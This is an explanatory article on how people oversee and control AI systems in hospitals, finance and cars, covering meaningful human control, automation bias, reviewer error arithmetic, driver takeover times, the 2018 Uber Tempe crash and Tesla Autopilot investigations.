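# Human control over AI systems in hospitals, vehicles, finance and homes

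## What does it mean for people to control an AI system?

Human control over an AI system is the ability of people to set, change or stop what the system does. For decades, mainly engineers and psychologists studied the subject, in aircraft, power stations and factories. It now concerns far more people, because AI systems drive cars, advise doctors, trade and lend, run household devices, forecast the weather and write text. A person, such as the driver, physician or loan officer, is usually still accountable for the result, but how much that person can do when the system is wrong varies greatly between settings.

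### Nominal and effective control

Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told the Wall Street Journal that she had followed an algorithm against her own judgment. The system had raised an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the hospital's protocol called for a blood test. "I just have to do it," she said, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Nurses vs. AI*, adding that she felt moral distress at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it. The test came back negative. But the hospital said that the protocol was a recommendation, that nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breached standards of care, and that physicians and nurses made the final decision.

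The hospital says Beebe could have refused, but she says she could not. A person has nominal control when an organisation assigns them to approve, monitor or override a system. They have effective control if their intervention changes the outcome when it should. One nurse's testimony cannot show how often people have nominal control without effective control, and a negative blood test does not prove that the alert was unreasonable, since doctors order such tests partly to rule a disease out. But the case does show that staff can have a written right to override a system (to reject or replace what it proposes) and still feel unable to use it in their routine work.

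A similar alert in Henderson, Nevada, ended differently. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how a sepsis flag led to an order for the nurse Adam Hart to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not handle the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument prescribed dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's refusal delayed the treatment, but the physician, who was there by chance, had the authority to change it.

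### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of human control use the image of a loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to diagrams by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor or valve, and the sensor detects the effect. A human in the loop was a working part of that circuit. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means only telling them what is going on, and people have come to mix the two meanings.

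A person is in the loop when the system's output takes effect only after they approve it. They are on the loop when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in, and out of the loop when they have no chance to intervene before its action takes effect. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for someone who has lost track of what a machine is doing, which can happen even when that person still has all the controls.

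Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing, for example because they are distracted. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux place the boundary between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

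One car can use all of these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, the car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any person could react. People may still have some influence over the braking if they can adjust its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves.

None of these labels measures how well a person oversees the system. A clerk who must click "approve" on every decision, and always does, is technically in the loop but oversees nothing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement a "veneer" of human oversight on an automated process. An attentive monitor with a working stop button may protect people better, even without approving individual decisions.

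Oversight means watching a system or checking its outputs, with the power to intervene or to have someone else intervene. Manheim and Homewood distinguish it from control largely by timing. They say control operates before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failure. An example is the limits that engineers build into a fuel-injection pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Oversight mostly detects failures afterwards or sets policy, as when a customer appeals an automated decision to a human reviewer. The boundary depends on what counts as part of the system, so an inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as an outside overseer or as part of the line. Wherever the boundary falls, their more important point is that oversight can prevent harm only if it connects to some means of control, since an alarm does little good if the person who hears it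 cannot act.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known attempt to define real human control began with military weapons. In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step that could be entirely legal. In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 compared these statements and argued that the minister's promise was too vague. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so promising "human control" rules out very little.

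Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, which it said requires at least three things. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Article 36 (2015) later told members of Parliament in a briefing that control had to amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

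The phrase came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. A paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each use of force. Control over civilian systems is ambiguous in the same way. For a car, it might mean control over the steering, the journey, or the software that runs the whole fleet.

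In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis that applies beyond weapons. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They then extended that process to include the machines through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

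Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was very accurate, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The animal itself, which was what people cared about, played no part in producing the outputs.

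*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing reasons close to an action from more distant ones. A self-driving car may track the close reasons when it slows, merges and yields to pedestrians as it should, but still fail to track a more distant one, such as the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who can understand what the system is able to do and who recognises that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving. With machines, several people can be involved without any of them meeting the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers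 who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so the tracing condition fails even though everyone meant well.

On this account, the person operating a system need not be the one who controls it. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, however its owner interprets them, and if the car copes badly with cyclists, planners can bring it back under control by giving it a separate lane. This breadth makes the theory somewhat vague. It does not specify whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends.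 Researchers have nevertheless begun to measure such control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with records of their behaviour in partially automated cars.

The idea of human control is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves. Baum and colleagues consider an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but she would miss a confidential draft sent to a journalist if she reviewed only broad patterns. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for referring a message back to her, let the agent work within them, then read the logs and revise the rules. She would then exercise control before and after the agent does its work, and would depend on having foreseen what matters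 and on the agent interpreting her rules as she meant them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual who oversees the system. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Someone who lacks any of the four has control in name only.

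Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives an overseer no causal power, and neither does the chance to object in a workplace that routinely ignores objections. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", and by her own account Beebe had one.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to see that a risk exists and what would reduce it. UC Davis Health once tried a chest sensor called BioButton that tracked patients' vital signs. According to Beebe, its notifications flagged changes without giving specifics. A nurse who receives such a notification is free to act but has little idea what to act on.

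Self-control, in this technical sense, is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues argue that if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, the oversight fails no matter how good the screens are. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, weakens both attention and knowledge.

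The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might use overrides against the applicants whom oversight should protect. Milder conflicts are probably more common. A personnel manager may have to both correct unfair rankings and invite only the top-ranked candidates. Employees who must file a report after each override may decide it is easier to agree with the machine.

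Sterz and colleagues observe that philosophers usually require the first three conditions together for moral responsibility. If they are right, an employer cannot make someone responsible for a system's errors merely by writing their name next to it. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and their account includes no threshold for how much is enough in a given setting.

A group that met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, has since turned these conditions into questions about a workplace. For monitoring, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the right information reaches the overseer in time, and whether the overseer notices it and reads it correctly. For intervention, it asks whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether acting is feasible given the time, effort and cost. When the researchers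 applied these questions to a hiring system, they found a risk that two officially designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They write that an organisation creates "the illusion of human control" when it makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

They also distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to spot bad outputs while the system appears to work normally. In synergy, the person has to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and machine together outperform either alone. An organisation can fall to a lower level without changing its rules. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that institutions may formally keep their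 human reviewers while the reviewers lose the time, evidence or authority to question what the machine recommends.

### Who holds control

Gaube and colleagues do not expect one overseer to do everything. In their medical example a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can insist on the retraining. Behind these roles stand four parties that can hold control over an AI system:

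- The person using it can accept, reject or stop a particular output.
- The deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, decides whether to run it at all, and sets the protocols and staffing around it.
- The developer, which builds it, can change or withdraw it for every customer.
- The regulator can set conditions for its sale and use, or forbid them.

Hospitals show how these powers differ. Beebe could not make BioButton's alerts more informative, but UC Davis Health could drop the device. It did so after a pilot of about a year, having found no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic that was substantially less accurate in later evaluations than advertised. Epic maintains that the model improved outcomes, and has since released a second version, which no nurse or hospital could have done. According to Scientific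 American, no single regulator reviews AI tools in American medicine the way one reviews new drugs, so hospitals often have to validate the tools themselves.

When one party loses control of an AI system, another may gain it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a driverless fleet whose passengers can only contact a remote overseer. The overseer can choose a route or put a car into a safe state, mostly when the car refers a problem, but split-second decisions remain with the vehicle and therefore with whoever designed it. The operator and developer have gained the control a driver would have had. In other cases, nobody gains the lost control. A smart toy in a family home may have no deployer, and EU law does not require private users to oversee the AI systems they use.

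### Two yardsticks

Two comparisons of results test whether human control of an AI system is effective. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, because otherwise the person adds nothing to the outcome. They should also do no worse than the person alone, since a worse result would mean the AI had hindered the person.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, pooled 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than one in ten, had tested the AI alone, so most experiments could not have shown whether adding a person improved the results.

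How well a human and an AI perform together depends on which does better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments. When the human was better, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. As AI systems improve, more tasks will fall into the second group.

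These are averages over very different tasks, and they mostly concern how well people and machines perform on ordinary cases. A person who adds nothing to ten thousand routine decisions may still be worth having if they prevent one fatal error, so measures of performance have to account for how severe the errors are as well as how many there are.

People also have limited room to improve on an AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items, so someone who always knew when to side with the humans could have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining the two sets of judgments gained 0.4 percentage points, because the benefit depends on recognising which of the AI's answers are wrong.

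## Why do people miss the errors of a machine that is usually right?

An AI system's wrong outputs become harder to recognise as they become rarer. The psychologist Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which studied the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator then has to check that the machine is working well and take over when it fails, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

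Bainbridge thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be "an impossible task". A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether a result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgment can be trusted. Bainbridge's argument applies less to outputs that are easier to check than to produce. For example, anyone with the original document can check a quotation in an AI-written summary if they have the attention, time and skill.

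### Fading attention and rare errors

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that automatic alarms should do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers often made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who must tick a box beside each AI output could easily do so without taking in the output.

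People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Professional radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The targets they look for at work are even rarer, appearing in well below 1% of cases in both cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

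People may miss rare errors partly because their attention fades. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss the rarer targets mainly because their minds wander. Other researchers think that people also give up sooner when targets are rare, or demand more evidence before they call something a target. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce these misses, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

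Participants in these experiments knew what they were looking for, such as a particular letter or a weapon. Reviewing AI outputs may be harder than these searches because an error may have no fixed appearance. For example, a fluent summary with one wrong date looks much like a correct one.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine too little, while automation bias affects how people weigh what they find when they do check. A complacent loan officer confirms the system's refusal without opening the applicant's file. An officer with automation bias opens the file, reads payslips that contradict the refusal, and still confirms it.

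*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed work on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Some of this is reasonable, since a busy person gains little from rechecking a system that is nearly always right. An employer can reduce complacency by giving the loan officer fewer other duties, but that will not help an officer who reads the payslips and still defers to the machine.

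One likely cause of automation bias is that people see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. They tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The reviewer starts to ask whether the displayed answer is plausible instead of what the right answer is, so a plausible error gets through. An organisation can counter this by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, but it then loses much of the time the system was supposed to save. Separate judgments are valuable because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, for this reason, pooling human and AI diagnoses gave better results than either alone.

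People can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. A reviewer can therefore accept wrong outputs, reject right ones, or do both.

### Too little time, too little practice

Reviewing 10,000 outputs at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. At five minutes each, it takes more than 20 weeks. An employer who bought an AI system to save labour has a reason to prefer the shorter reviews.

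Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has had no time to do this and must act on minimal information. Checking a computer also adds work. In one study that Bainbridge cited, operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and had to check the computer as well.

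Skills fade when people stop using them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, the expert may have become a novice again, and will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. She worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems might then need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. Researchers have since reported signs of this loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

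### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case, catches 30% of the errors, and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 60 errors and misses 140, but also introduces 98 new errors among the 9,800 correct outputs. The total number of errors rises from 200 to 238.

To break even, the reviewer could wrongly override only 60 of the 9,800 correct outputs, or about 0.61%. More generally, let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The share of wrong cases after review is then:

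*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

This is smaller than *e* only if *f* is below *ce*/(1 − *e*). As the AI improves, *e* shrinks, and the reviewer must wrongly override a smaller share of correct outputs to still reduce the total number of errors. In the table below, only the quality of the AI changes. The reviewer always catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs.

| AI errors in 10,000 cases | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Errors after review | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
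|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 | 3.33% |
| 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 | 1.58% |
| 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 | 0.61% |
| 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 107 | 0.03% |

This reviewer removes 210 errors from the worst system and adds 97 to the best one. If the AI makes fewer than about 99 errors in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 1% of its correct outputs will add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every error the AI makes.

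Real reviewers would probably not keep catching errors and overriding correct outputs at the same rates as the AI improved. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they would catch a smaller share of the errors. They might also come to trust the system and override fewer correct outputs, so they would introduce fewer errors of their own. If they stopped overriding anything, they would introduce no errors but would also fix none.

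In other words, review reduces errors only if more than half of overrides are right. The reviewer in the example overrides the AI 158 times and is right 60 times, or 38% of the time. An organisation that later learns the right answers in the cases where its staff overrode the AI can calculate this percentage without knowing how many errors they missed.

A reviewer who fixes 60 errors and introduces 98 is still worth having if the average fixed error would have done more than about 1.6 times as much harm as the average new one. For example, stopping 60 dangerous prescriptions may well justify 98 unnecessary calls to a pharmacist.

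### What experiments have found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people and AI do better together. They searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, 74 of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

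The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In these tasks, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better by 0.19, but this result rested on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Decision tasks supplied about 85% of the comparisons, and in over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The evidence therefore mostly concerns the kind of review that organisations rely on when they put a human in the loop.

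Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues to illustrate why the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The experiment used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

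The results varied enormously between experiments, and most of the AI systems were simpler than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss. But *AutoAnalysis*, which the same three researchers built to cover generative AI, found the loss again, and it shares almost no studies with the earlier work. It also found that people and AI did better when they divided the labour, for example by handling different parts of a task. That might be due to other features of those experiments, but it fits the arithmetic, because someone who takes on the parts the AI does badly has fewer of the AI's correct outputs to spoil.

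Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) dispute the pessimistic reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reexamined the same 74 studies and found that only ten gave participants feedback, in at least some conditions, on whether the answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. When people received explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, the pair did better by 0.30, though this estimate has wide uncertainty and rests on only 24 comparisons.

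None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues cannot show that it caused the improvement. They do make a good case that the laboratory results understate what people could achieve with practice. But many workplaces resemble the experiments without feedback. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so a loan officer can confirm thousands of refusals without learning which were mistaken.

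### Planting known errors

An organisation cannot easily count the errors its reviewers miss. Airports plant fake threats to measure how many their baggage screeners miss. Real bombs and guns rarely appear in hand luggage, so a system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. The airport records the share of planted threats that each screener finds. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

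Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 34% of the planted images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener who finds a planted gun because it seems to float above a laptop may miss a real one, so a high score on planted threats does not guarantee that screeners will catch real threats as often.

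A hospital or bank could do something similar by mixing AI outputs it knows to be wrong, and others it knows to be correct, into a reviewer's queue. It could then measure how often the reviewer catches the wrong outputs and how often they override the correct ones, which are the two rates the arithmetic requires. It would also have to make sure that no planted error ever reached a patient or customer.

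The catch rate is easier to measure than the rate of wrong overrides. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 22% and 40%. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. When the AI errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer breaks even at a wrong-override rate of 0.61%. That rate falls inside the range, so even a test of this size might not show whether the reviewer was helping.

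Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker and colleagues had students search for letters that appeared rarely, and found that adding trials with planted letters helped them find more of the real ones, apparently because the letters seemed more common. This helps if the planting continues, but a short test will overstate how well reviewers perform when they go back to a queue with few errors. Bainbridge had warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, since they would stop trusting it. Airport systems reduce that risk by telling screeners straight away that a threat they found was a test.

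The benefit extended only to the kind of target that the researchers planted. In one experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, but for some of them the planted targets were all the same letter. Those students became better at finding that letter but not the other. A hospital that plants wrong drug doses in AI-written notes might therefore measure, and even improve, how well its doctors spot wrong doses without learning whether they would notice that the AI had left out an allergy.

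## Can a driver take over in time from a car that steers itself?

A driver supervising a car that steers itself may have only seconds to take over, whereas a loan officer can spend a few more minutes on a doubtful case. Whether that is enough time depends largely on what the driver was doing when the car made a mistake.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, within set conditions such as a motorway in good weather. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

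Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that those owners remain responsible for the car at all times. UN Regulation 171 likewise leaves responsibility with the driver, because driver assistance systems do not completely take over the driving.

### From the alert to the steering wheel

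Suppose a Level 3 car approaches a crash that blocks its lane while the driver is watching a film. The car sounds an alert, which the driver has to notice and recognise as a request to take over. The driver then has to look up, work out how fast the car is going and whether the next lane is free, choose between braking and steering, carry out the manoeuvre and steady the car. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) points out that an alert may get the driver's attention but leave too little time to make sense of the scene, and that a quick response can still be clumsy.

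Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one analysis it cites, of 520 cases from earlier research, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A minority of drivers take much longer than the average, so a car that allows only enough time for the average driver will leave some people too little.

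At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres every second:

| Interval | Seconds | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.72 | 83 m |
| Warning time common in experiments | 7 | 214 m |
| Usual minimum wait under UN Regulation 157 | 10 | 306 m |
| Slowest study average | 19.79 | 605 m |

An average driver who brakes at once needs about 150 metres to stop, including roughly 67 metres of hard braking on a dry road. That is well within the distance the car would cover during a seven-second warning. But takeover time ends when the driver first acts, whether or not they have understood the situation. In an early experiment, Gold and colleagues found that drivers with seven seconds' warning still had a poor grasp of what was around them. Liang and colleagues calculated that the warning times researchers recommend leave drivers an average of six seconds after they first act.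 Drivers may mistake a much earlier warning for a false alarm.

Most of these figures come from driving simulators, where people know they will be asked to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times while doing a memory task, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A driver who has been reading for an hour on a motorway is probably less ready to take over.

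A Level 2 driver may get no alert. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which concerns driving on real roads, notes that drivers start many Level 2 interventions without any request from the car. These drivers first have to notice that the car is making a mistake, and measurements that begin with an alert leave out the time this takes.

### The ten-second rule

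The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for cars that keep their lane without supervision on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. It has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must signal the driver to take over and must keep steering itself in the meantime. It immediately switches off any film on its built-in screens, and it must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and stops. It must wait at least ten seconds after the first signal before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. Some cars can move to the hard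 shoulder first, while others stop in their lane.

Under the regulation, manufacturers should aim for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. A car that held 110 km/h for the full ten seconds and then braked at that rate would stop about 420 metres and 18 seconds after the first alert.

Under the rule, the driver may still have less than ten seconds before reaching a hazard. For something foreseeable, such as a motorway exit, the car must signal the driver to take over early enough that it could stop by itself before getting there. For something unexpected, such as a load falling from a lorry, it must signal as soon as it detects the problem, which may be much less than ten seconds away. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. The regulation therefore does not rely on the driver in the last few seconds, when someone who has been looking away is least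 able to help.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

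The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. As a result, it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to prevent needless stops, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the car did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

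Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

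An alert at the first detection might have saved Herzberg. At about 70 km/h, a driver with an average takeover time would still have had some 55 metres to brake, roughly twice the distance the car needed to stop. But the software had not yet determined that she was in danger, and an operator who heard an alert for every unidentified object would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona prosecuted no one else, although the NTSB had found failures throughout the company.

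### Tesla's record

Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, spent more than two years investigating crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 59 of them, it found that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. These drivers had more time than most people need to take over in a simulator, so slow reflexes are an unlikely explanation. Many were probably not paying attention, or expected the car to react.

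In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

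In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver, George McGee, two-thirds responsible. McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

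NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets. By March 2026 it had three investigations under way at once, according to Electrek:

- The first concerns fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal.
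- The second covers cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA knew of 58 such incidents when it began, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported.
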